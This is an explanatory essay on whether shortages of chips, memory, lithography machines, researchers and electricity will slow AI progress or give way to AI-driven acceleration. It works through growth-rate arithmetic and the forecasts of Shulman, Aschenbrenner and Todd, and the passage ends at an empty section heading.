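# Will AI progress accelerate or slow when chips and researchers run short?

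## The argument that AI progress must soon speed up or slow down

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved over the past fifteen years largely because developers have put more and more computing power and research labour into it. AI's use of both has grown faster than the world's supply, which can continue only while companies can draw chips, electricity, money and trained people away from other uses. Several writers have concluded that growth at this pace must end within about a decade, and that progress will then either accelerate, because AI systems have become good enough to do the work of the people and machines that are running short, or slow down. The first outcome is called an intelligence explosion, a term that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

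### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it data, grades its output and adjusts the parameters to make the next output slightly better, repeating this over trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly ten-thousandfold over the whole period. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took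 about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Developers have also learned to get more out of each operation. Better network designs and training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that less compute is needed to reach the same level of performance. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, revised October 2026), Benjamin Todd estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Todd puts the growth of training compute at fourfold a year, so by his estimates effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. With Epoch AI's slightly higher figure of fivefold, it would grow 15-fold.

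Growth this fast is easier to express in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Twelvefold growth in a year is about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Todd estimates that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 over three months could instead have trained a model as good as the earlier GPT-2 about 300,000 times.

Compute and algorithms are less separate than multiplying them implies. Some algorithmic improvements work only in very large models, and others came from experiments that nobody could have run on fewer chips. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would therefore suffer too.

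### Why the largest training runs have outgrown the stock of chips

The compute stock is the total computing capacity of all installed AI chips, whether they train models, run experiments or serve users. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grows about threefold a year, because spending on AI chips doubles each year and the chips become about 1.6 times as efficient at AI work. Epoch AI's count of chips from all the major designers gives a similar figure, 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

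The compute used in the largest training runs can grow fivefold a year while the world's stock of chips only triples, because a run's compute depends on how many of those chips it uses and for how long. At these rates, the largest runs' share of the world's available chip-hours must grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, every year. Part of this growth comes from longer runs, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lasted about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. The remaining factor of about 1.2 would then come from each run using a larger share of the chips. This arithmetic is rough, because the three rates cover different periods, but neither trend can continue indefinitely. A run cannot use more than all of the world's chips, and runs of more than about nine months do not seem to make economic sense. On trend, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027.

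Growth of this kind comes from taking a larger share of the total, so it ends when that share can't get any larger. After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the stock does. The stock may not keep tripling either, because it can't grow faster than the additions to it for long. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in those sales is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

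### The argument step by step

Stripped of its numbers, the argument runs as follows.

1. The inputs to AI progress, chiefly compute and research labour, have been growing exponentially.
2. The world's supply of these inputs is finite, or grows much more slowly than AI's use of them.
3. The pace of AI progress depends on how fast the inputs grow.
4. Therefore, once AI's use has caught up with the supply, either AI itself replaces the scarce inputs or progress slows.

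Step 3 is the least obvious. The historical record suggests that a laboratory with a large but constant number of chips would not keep making progress at a constant rate. Each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain in performance across many tests, so the pace of progress from compute depends on how many orders of magnitude developers add each year. Fivefold annual growth adds 0.7 orders of magnitude, and twofold growth adds 0.3. If training compute went from quintupling to doubling each year, the part of progress that comes from compute would slow to a little over two-fifths of its former pace.

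Research labour is a similar constraint. Each discovery is harder than the last, and 80,000 Hours infers that a constant rate of algorithmic progress ultimately requires an exponentially growing workforce. Labour and compute are also linked, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

AI companies can exhaust the spare share of the world's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) and researchers, meaning the part of the supply that is now used for other work. People often say that AI will "exhaust" the supply itself, which is misleading because training a model does not use up chips or researchers as a furnace uses up coal. Once the spare share is gone, AI companies' use of chips or researchers does not fall, but it can grow only as fast as the total supply.

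Several such shares are nested inside one another. A training run uses a share of its developer's chips, the developer has a share of the world's AI chips, AI chips make up a share of the world's advanced chip production, and spending on all of this is a share of world income. Each share can rise for a time. When an inner share stops rising, the smaller quantity grows only as fast as the larger one it is part of, which may still be growing unusually fast because its own share is rising. Any slowdown of this kind could therefore come in several steps, years apart.

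### How long the spare share lasts

A short formula gives the time until AI's use of an input meets the supply. Call the number of times over that present use could be multiplied before it reached the available supply the headroom. If AI takes a quarter of something today, the headroom is four. Let use and supply each grow by a constant factor every year. Use gains on supply by the ratio of the two factors, so the gap closes when that ratio, multiplied by itself once for each year that passes, equals the headroom. Solving for the number of years gives

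t = ln(headroom) / ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm and demand must be growing faster than supply.

Suppose AI uses a tenth of the supply of some input, so that the headroom is 10. AI's demand for the input quadruples every year, while the supply doubles. AI then reaches the limit of the supply after t = ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3 years, and from then on its use of the input can only double each year. Starting from a hundredth of the supply, with ten times as much headroom, would add only another 3.3 years. If the headroom stays at 10 but producers manage to triple the supply each year, AI reaches the limit after 8 years. Because exponential growth uses up even a large reserve quickly, estimates of how fast the supply can grow matter more than estimates of how much of an input is left.

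The same logic applies to a real case in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with the rest going to other developers, recommendation systems, cloud customers and other uses. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. These estimates are tentative, and the newsletter calls the projection naive. It also doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" once their share can't grow much further, because companies that spend the same amount on chips every year still add to their stock, the chips still improve, and researchers can still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

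### Shulman's argument from orders of magnitude

Nothing so far addresses whether AI will be good enough in time to replace the scarce inputs. The best-known attempt to estimate that probability without knowing how advanced AI works comes from Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He explained it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

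Shulman starts from the premise that we don't know how much compute it takes to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It would be very surprising if the amount of computing a fruit fly's brain does in one minute were enough. It would also be surprising if developers needed more than a brute-force re-run of evolution, because they have shortcuts that evolution lacked. Training adjusts every part of a network in the direction that reduces its errors, whereas evolution keeps producing the same fatal mutations. Shulman suggests spreading probability fairly evenly across the many orders of magnitude between these bounds, with similar weight on 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

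Shulman then considers how fast the field is moving through this range. Compute for AI has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since the early 1950s. A little over half of that growth took from 1952 to 2010, and the rest took just over a decade, so the recent pace is about four times the old one. He estimates that the present scale-up, taken to its conclusion over ten years or so, will cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude. If the probability of reaching AGI is spread evenly over that remaining range, about half of it falls within those ten years, assuming people build AGI at some point.

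The result depends heavily on the even spread of belief, which reflects a lack of knowledge about the answer. The table shows how the result changes when only the spread of belief varies and the field still crosses the same range of compute in ten years.

| How belief is spread | Probability that falls in the ten years |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude | 50% |
| Highest at today's level, falling steadily to zero at the top of the range | 75% |
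| Zero at today's level, rising steadily to the top of the range | 25% |
| Evenly, but over a range twice as wide | 25% |
| Evenly, with 20% set aside for the case that no amount of compute suffices | 40% |
| Evenly over the next hundred years, whatever happens to compute | 10% |

None of these spreads is absurd. Someone who thinks current systems already do most of what a researcher does will favour the 75%, while someone who thinks they lack something fundamental may well prefer a wider range or set aside more probability. The 50% is therefore weak as a forecast, and more useful as a reply to those who would give every year of the coming century the same probability and so arrive at 10%.

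The argument is much stronger in claiming that the yearly chance of AGI falls when progress slows. Suppose that after ten years the field drops back to a quarter of its speed, roughly its pace before 2010. If the likelihood of AGI is spread evenly across orders of magnitude of compute, the chance of reaching it is 5 percentage points in each of the ten fast years and 1.25 points in each year after that. Given that AGI has not yet arrived, the chance for the coming year falls from about 9% in the last fast year to 2.5% in the first slow one. The fourfold drop in points at the slowdown would be the same under any spread without a sudden jump at that level of compute, because the likelihood per order of magnitude is the same just before and just after, and only the speed has changed.

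Three years later, Grok 4, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, has passed the lowest of Shulman's three marks without being AGI. It is 8.3 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁵. Training runs would cover half that distance in about six years if they grew fivefold a year, and in about fourteen if they doubled each year. So whether the years around 2030 are special depends on how long the fast growth lasts, which Shulman's probability argument takes as given.

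Shulman thinks an intelligence explosion could begin before AI matches people at everything, once it contributes about as much to research as human researchers do. Software advances that used to double effective compute in eight months, for example, would then do so in four. Such an AI could have serious weaknesses and make up for them by being cheap and numerous. If he is right, progress could accelerate without full AGI, provided that AI reaches this level before chips and researchers run short and that each round of improvement yields more research capacity than the next requires.

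### Aschenbrenner's one-time gains and Todd's two races

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, gave the dilemma its most quoted form in 2024, under the heading "It's this decade or bust" in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness. He had once been sceptical of short timelines because singling out his own decade seemed arbitrary. He changed his mind for the reason Shulman gives: uncertainty about what AGI takes should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years. Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade at its fastest. Aschenbrenner expected about 5 in the four years after GPT-4 and over 10 in the decade. His estimate has held up reasonably well so far, since growth of 12 to 15 times a year, as in the figures above, comes to 4.3 to 4.7 orders of magnitude in four years.

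What he adds is an account of why the rush must end. He lists three sources of growth and treats each as a gain that the industry can make only once:

- Spending. Developers used to think a million dollars outrageous for a single model, and by the end of the decade they may be building clusters for 100 billion dollars or a trillion. Beyond that they come up against what large companies, and indeed whole economies, can afford, and further growth has to wait for GDP at about 2% a year.
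- Hardware. AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers have specialised them, moving from general processors to GPUs and from 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Once chips are fully specialised, little of this extra gain remains.
- Algorithms. Laboratories are picking the low-hanging fruit, and before long most of the suitable scientific talent will already work on AI. Aschenbrenner expects a slower pace here and no hard limit, and he calls this the most uncertain item of the three.

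After the early 2030s, if AGI has not arrived, he foresees a "slow slog".

Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* covers the other branch. Aschenbrenner supposes that AI systems can do an AI researcher's job and that the chips of the late 2020s can run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. He expects progress would then run about ten times faster, with a decade of algorithmic advances in a year. This speedup is far smaller than the millionfold increase in research effort because experiments would still have to share a limited number of chips, the last tenth of a researcher's job might take another year or two to automate, and ideas get harder to find.

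Automated researchers might only keep AI progress at its old rate, since each new idea takes more effort to find. Aschenbrenner calls this a "knife-edge assumption" because the extra effort would have to match the extra difficulty exactly, and a million-fold increase in research effort is far more than past progress has needed. He is right about exact balance, but his argument is less convincing as a reason to rule out a long stretch of roughly constant progress, because he treats the million-fold increase as arriving almost at once. If AI takes over research work gradually, over the same years in which the growth of compute slows, the two effects could partly cancel for some time without much of a coincidence.

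Todd's version in 80,000 Hours is the most recent and the mildest. He describes one race for AI models to earn enough revenue to pay for the next round of training before it becomes unaffordable, and another for them to start contributing to algorithmic research before companies run out of human researchers to hire. Todd thinks current trends can last until at least 2028 and that the decisive period will be 2028–2032. He expects the time needed to expand chip production to be a bigger obstacle than money, and the pool of researchers to thin out in the early 2030s. He guesses that if growth in compute and the workforce both fell sharply, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years. He repeatedly says that he is simplifying, that any slowdown would be gradual, and that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might ease several of the limits.

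Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Todd agree on the argument's overall form and roughly on the date, but they disagree about step 2. Shulman mostly takes the length of the scale-up as given. Aschenbrenner has growth continuing until it is limited by the size of the economy, while Todd has chip factories limiting it at a level of spending reached some years earlier. Evidence that one of these limits can be overcome could leave the others in place. The three statements are also not independent findings, since Todd recommends Aschenbrenner's chapter as perhaps the most compelling case for rapid progress, and Patel introduces Shulman as the source of many of the biggest ideas of Patel's other guests.

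### What logic settles and what it leaves open

Part of the argument follows from growth rates alone. If AI's use of an input grows faster than the supply, eventually either the use must slow to the pace of the supply, or the supply must speed up to the pace of the use. Either way, there is a trend break, meaning a lasting change in a growth rate. Even carrying on as before involves one. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading laboratories had absorbed the spare compute and still wanted to quadruple their own every year, the industry's investment would have to more than double annually from a base of perhaps a trillion dollars, which could happen only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

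The date of the break cannot be deduced from logic alone, because the formula for the runway is very sensitive to small differences between growth rates, and nobody knows those rates precisely. With a headroom of 10 and a supply that triples each year, the runway is 8 years if demand grows fourfold each year, 4.5 years if it grows fivefold and 3.3 years if it grows sixfold. Epoch AI's confidence interval for growth in training compute covers the same range, from fourfold to sixfold. The sharpness of the break cannot be deduced from logic alone either, because it depends on how many of the nested shares fill up at about the same time.

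Logic alone does even less to settle which way AI capabilities would move, because that depends on step 3, and the link between inputs and capabilities has been loose in recent years. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Capabilities sped up over this period even though the computing power of newly sold chips, a main input, grew much more slowly than it had in 2023.

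This counts against any version of the argument in which a dip in chip growth promptly slows progress, but it counts less against the argument over a longer period. The reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model problems with checkable answers and strengthen whatever led to correct ones. In 2024 the method used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could increase the compute spent on it far faster than the total. According to 80,000 Hours, it now uses the majority, so it can grow only in line with training compute as a whole. At least part of the recent speed-up therefore looks like another one-time gain. Todd points out that a new method of comparable importance has appeared every year or two, and he expects at least one more by 2030. He also thinks researchers keep finding such methods because the compute and talent available to them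 keep growing.

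## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

How long compute can keep growing depends first on how many advanced chips the industry can make. Designers can release a better chip every year or two, and owners can move chips between uses almost immediately. But making more chips requires factories and machines that very few companies know how to build, and those companies rely on equally specialised suppliers.

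### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (Hindustan Times, spring 2026). Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel (no relation), who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by a factor of 1.5 to 2. At that rate, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 each year.

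Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures all the leading AI chips. It builds their circuits in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. TSMC names its processes after nominal sizes in nanometres (nm), and the most advanced are now 3 nm and 2 nm. A new fab usually takes two to three years to build.

TSMC is expanding much faster than it used to. In October 2026 it told investors that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. It is now building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC expects to double its 2 nm capacity in 2027 and is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work,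 周 (2026) reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. Another 3 nm fab, which TSMC announced in October, should start production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

Fabs in turn need lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto the wafer. The most advanced layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each EUV machine costs 300 to 400 million dollars. Its mirrors, mostly from the German firm Carl Zeiss, must be almost free of defects, and Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss have the skills to make them. He says the machine's supply chain has more than 10,000 suppliers. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. In March, Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026,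 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030.

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. By Patel's figures, making one gigawatt (GW) of Nvidia's newest chips, known as Rubin, each year occupies about three and a half EUV machines. A gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm circuits, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.

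After the wafer stage, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side in one package, using a process called CoWoS. Packaging held back AI chip production a few years ago, but it is simpler than making wafers, and TSMC expanded it faster. The packages are also getting bigger, so each can hold more silicon. According to 周, TSMC already mass-produces packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine exposes at once, and it plans packages 14 times that area, with up to 20 stacks of memory, for 2028.

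The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. One stack of the latest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, roughly 20 to 40 times as much as ordinary DRAM could through the same length of chip edge. But a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces three or four gigabytes for phones and laptops. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers.

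Memory production is currently harder to expand than logic production. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and started again only after prices had risen sharply. Since a memory fab takes about two years to build, Dylan Patel expects little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028. He thinks the main constraint is clean rooms (the dust-free halls inside fabs) in 2026 and 2027, and will shift to EUV machines in 2028 or 2029.

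### Where the recent growth came from

The computing power of the AI chips made in a year is the product of three quantities: the number of leading-edge wafers, the share of them used for AI, and the computing power per wafer. The total has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's chip sales figures. Nobody publishes all three components, so the split in the table is rough. 80,000 Hours estimates that chip efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, combining a factor of about 1.3 from faster processing with another 1.3 from better adaptation to AI. The table assumes that output of leading-edge wafers has grown 20% a year, well above the historical growth of TSMC's total capacity, and attributes the rest of the growth to AI's rising share.

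| Yearly growth factor | All chip improvement continues | Only faster processing counts |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| More leading-edge wafers (assumed) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Larger AI share of those wafers | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total once the share stops rising | 1.9 | 1.6 |

AI's rising share of TSMC's capacity is the clearest one-time gain. TSMC used to devote most of its best capacity to phones, and even in 2025 Apple took the vast majority of 3 nm output. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, other processors and networking, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm is also a one-time gain, because TSMC has a limited number of old lines.

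Part of the improvement in chips is the one-time gain from specialisation that Aschenbrenner describes. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits made chips about ten times faster at AI work. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 was built around 16-bit numbers, the later Hopper chips around 8-bit ones, and Rubin mostly uses 4-bit and 6-bit ones, which leaves few further steps. Smaller transistors no longer make up for this as they once would have. According to an Asterisk essay written when GPT-4 was new, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, although designers could still fit more transistors on a chip. Future gains will have to come increasingly from larger packages, faster connections and better memory, so it is risky to assume that 1.6-fold growth will last.

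### What happens when the share is full

80,000 Hours considers a case where AI already uses about half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. AI chip output can then double once more by taking over the other half. After that, it can grow only as fast as TSMC adds fabs, which is limited by how fast ASML delivers machines. If chip output then rises by 20% a year from 2029 and performance per chip improves by 30% a year, computing power grows by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

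If chips get 1.3 times better each year, AI companies that want to triple their compute annually need 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3, times as many chips each year. With a headroom of 2 and supply growing 1.2-fold a year, the runway formula gives ln 2 / ln (2.3 / 1.2), or about 1.1 years left.

These are low-case assumptions, and 80,000 Hours says only that ASML might do no better. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports larger plans from ASML, which intended to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If both increases apply to EUV machines, ASML would make almost 120 of them in 2028 and pass Dylan Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. The next table shows what would happen if the whole supply chain sustained a 30% expansion.

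| Growth in chip output | Improvement per chip | Time until the share is full | Yearly growth in new compute after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 1.1 years | 1.6-fold |
| 30% | 30% | 1.2 years | 1.7-fold |
| 30% | 60% | 1.9 years | 2.1-fold |

Even the most favourable of these cases falls well short of tripling. The date also barely changes, because a headroom of 2 is so small.

Wafer output depends on all the EUV machines in use, including those ASML shipped in earlier years. Dylan Patel put that number at 250 to 300 when he spoke. Adding the deliveries he expected gives about 700 machines by the end of 2030, with the total growing by 17% to 20% a year from 2028. That is close to the 20% in the example, but it isn't independent confirmation, because 80,000 Hours took its figure partly from Patel. If ASML instead raised its deliveries by 30% every year through 2030, the number in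 use would grow by 25% to 28% a year. Actual capacity could grow somewhat faster than the number of machines, because ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers.

The headroom is less certain than the example implies. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a second interview from later in 2026, Dylan Patel expects the industry to add 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, roughly 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, AI would use only about 30% of the world's EUV machines in 2026 and about 55% in 2029. The rest make chips and memory for phones, computers and other products, and many are older and slower. Manufacturers can't switch them all to AI chips quickly, but conversions like TSMC's could free some of them. A headroom of 3.3 instead of 2 would extend the first case in the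 table from 1.1 years to 1.8.

If AI's share of chip production reached its limit, growth in the compute stock would slow gradually. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, so two-thirds of it is new, and the computing power added each year then grows by only 56% annually. The stock would still double in the first year, grow 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third, with growth gradually approaching 1.56-fold a year. Growth in chip sales would therefore slow before growth in total available compute.

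### Skilled workers as a limit

Machines and fabs also need people who can build and run them. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, analyses what could hold back chip manufacturing over the next decade and identifies human capital as the bottleneck. From that limit, they conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to yield more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. This makes some scenarios of near-term transformative AI less likely, though they still consider a large expansion plausible.

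The ceiling is probably far above what even rapid growth in chip supply would allow by the end of 2034. Dylan Patel's figures imply about 80 GW of AI computing worldwide at the end of 2026. If each gigawatt powers the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that stock could perform about 2.5 × 10³⁰ operations in a year of continuous use. If the stock then tripled every year until the end of 2034, the cumulative total would be roughly 2.5 × 10³⁴ operations, a fortieth of the ceiling. Counting lower-precision operations, which newer chips perform faster, would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

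So the ceiling that Negele and colleagues find would not by itself force a slowdown around 2030. It matters more for scenarios in which AI needs enormous amounts of compute. A single training run of 10³⁵ operations, the highest of Shulman's three marks, would use a tenth of all the computation the world's chips could perform by 2034. The shortage of specialists at firms such as Zeiss may matter sooner, because a shortfall of a few hundred people can delay the entire supply chain without showing up in industry-wide estimates.

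### Supply in late 2026

Manufacturers have already committed much of their output for the next few years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter and that some customers want to secure orders for 2030. According to 박, TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and says manufacturing equipment also remains scarce.

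The memory shortage is at least as severe. All three makers of HBM said by spring that they had sold most of their 2026 supply, and Hindustan Times reported that demand was likely to exceed supply for at least three more years. By late 2026 Micron had contracts for over 75% of its deliveries in fiscal 2027, according to Fakti.bg. AI could in principle still take a lot more memory from other buyers, since *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a newsletter article, forecasts that AI will use only 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. That would make phones more expensive, and Dylan Patel forecast in March that higher memory prices could cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. This forecast seems to conflict with his claim in the same interview that no more capacity can be shifted from phones and computers to AI.

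Rental prices offer a check on what manufacturers say about demand, and they indicate that buyers cannot get enough new chips. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so its rent would normally fall. Dylan Patel estimates that it would have dropped from about 2 dollars an hour in 2024 to about 1 dollar in 2026 if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted. Instead, it rose by around 30% between November 2025 and the spring of 2026, and some AI companies signed two- or three-year contracts at up to 2.40 dollars an hour.

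Future demand is harder to judge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from a few AI companies. A shortage also gives buyers a reason to order more than they need, so customers will probably end up buying less than they have ordered.

### Whether AI revenue could buy faster expansion

If AI earns trillions of dollars, its developers could pay suppliers to expand faster. 80,000 Hours makes this point about the chipmaker TSMC, which had invested only about 150 billion dollars in five years. Expansion costs little compared with the revenue AI chips can generate. A gigawatt data centre costs about 50 billion dollars, while the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make its chips cost 1.2 billion and can make another gigawatt's worth the following year.

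In the second interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 6 billion dollars invested in fabs lets the industry produce one gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, the first gigawatt earns money for five years, the second for four and so on, which makes 15 gigawatt-years. He assumes revenue of 100 billion dollars per gigawatt a year, or 1.5 trillion in total. Dylan Patel puts Anthropic's best figure so far at half that rate, which would still yield 750 billion. Operating costs, data centres and research would take much of this, but even a small part would cover the 6 billion dollars many times over.

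Dylan Patel agrees that high profits will lead suppliers to expand, but he expects it to take longer. Each company passes its suppliers a more cautious forecast than the one it receives, so a surge in demand for AI takes years to reach the makers of mirrors and lasers. These makers also remember earlier booms that ended in idle factories. He thinks offering Zeiss $10 billion to expand would make a difference, but someone would have to do the same for every other supplier in the chain. He doesn't expect this within the next few years, partly because the AI industry's investment, perhaps $2 trillion in 2027, would still far exceed the leading AI companies' revenue.

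Events since the spring partly support both of them. Hindustan Times found that hardware suppliers had raised their investment by only half since 2024, while the five largest cloud companies had tripled theirs. At that time, TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026, and analysts expected $65 billion in 2027. By October, TSMC's budget for 2026 was $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The analysts' average for 2027 had risen to $75 billion, and UBS predicted $90 billion. In March, Zeiss had not planned to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year, but it accepted that target within months. High profits are clearly changing suppliers' plans, but most of the added capacity will not produce chips before 2028.

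Other sources might add to the supply of chips. Dwarkesh Patel suggests going back to older 7 nm fabs, which don't need EUV machines. Each chip would do less work, so developers would have to spread a model over more chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Dylan Patel thinks a return to older fabs could happen if compute becomes valuable enough. He also considers it reasonable that China could add 50 GW in 2029, much of it with its own chips, though these might do only as much work as 20 GW of American ones. Elon Musk's planned Terafab is unlikely to start production before 2028 and would need many of the same scarce machines. AI might eventually speed up chip design and manufacturing.

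Past predictions of a hardware ceiling are a reason for some caution about new ones. The Asterisk essay considered a scenario in which slow memory would let training compute only triple by 2030, but training compute has since more than tripled in a single year. Developers have also overcome shortages of chip packaging. A shortage of EUV machines would be harder to overcome because only one company makes them and no substitute is close to ready.

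More spending could therefore speed up growth considerably in the 2030s, but it would be unlikely to keep compute tripling once AI's share of chip production can't rise any further. Based on Dylan Patel's March figures, the world will have about 425 EUV machines at the end of 2027. If AI were already using all of them, increasing chip output 2.3-fold in 2028 would take about 550 more, nearly five times as many as ASML could deliver that year under its expansion plan. Until suppliers can expand, extra spending mostly raises prices. SpaceX has already rented out computing power for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, compared with the usual $10 million to $15 million.

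## Electricity, construction and lead times

A finished chip can't be used until it is installed in a building with enough power and cooling. Power plants, grid connections and large buildings take years to complete, and local politicians can stop them. How much compute AI companies can add therefore depends partly on lead time, the time between deciding to build something and using it.

### From chips to electricity demand

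A data centre's electricity demand is the number of chips multiplied by the power each one draws, plus the power used by the other computing equipment and the cooling. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts (MW). GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the whole site needs about 175 MW. A site that draws one gigawatt (1,000 MW) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

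Newer chips do more work per watt, but developers have used this to compute more rather than to save electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the compute of frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, while the power they drew grew only 2.1-fold. Because the runs also got longer, the energy each one used grew about threefold a year, which implies that energy efficiency improved by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 a year. On this trend, the largest training runs will need about 10 GW by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed.

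The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If simple AI text queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length and carrying out long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and these uses are growing quickly.

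### How much electricity AI uses

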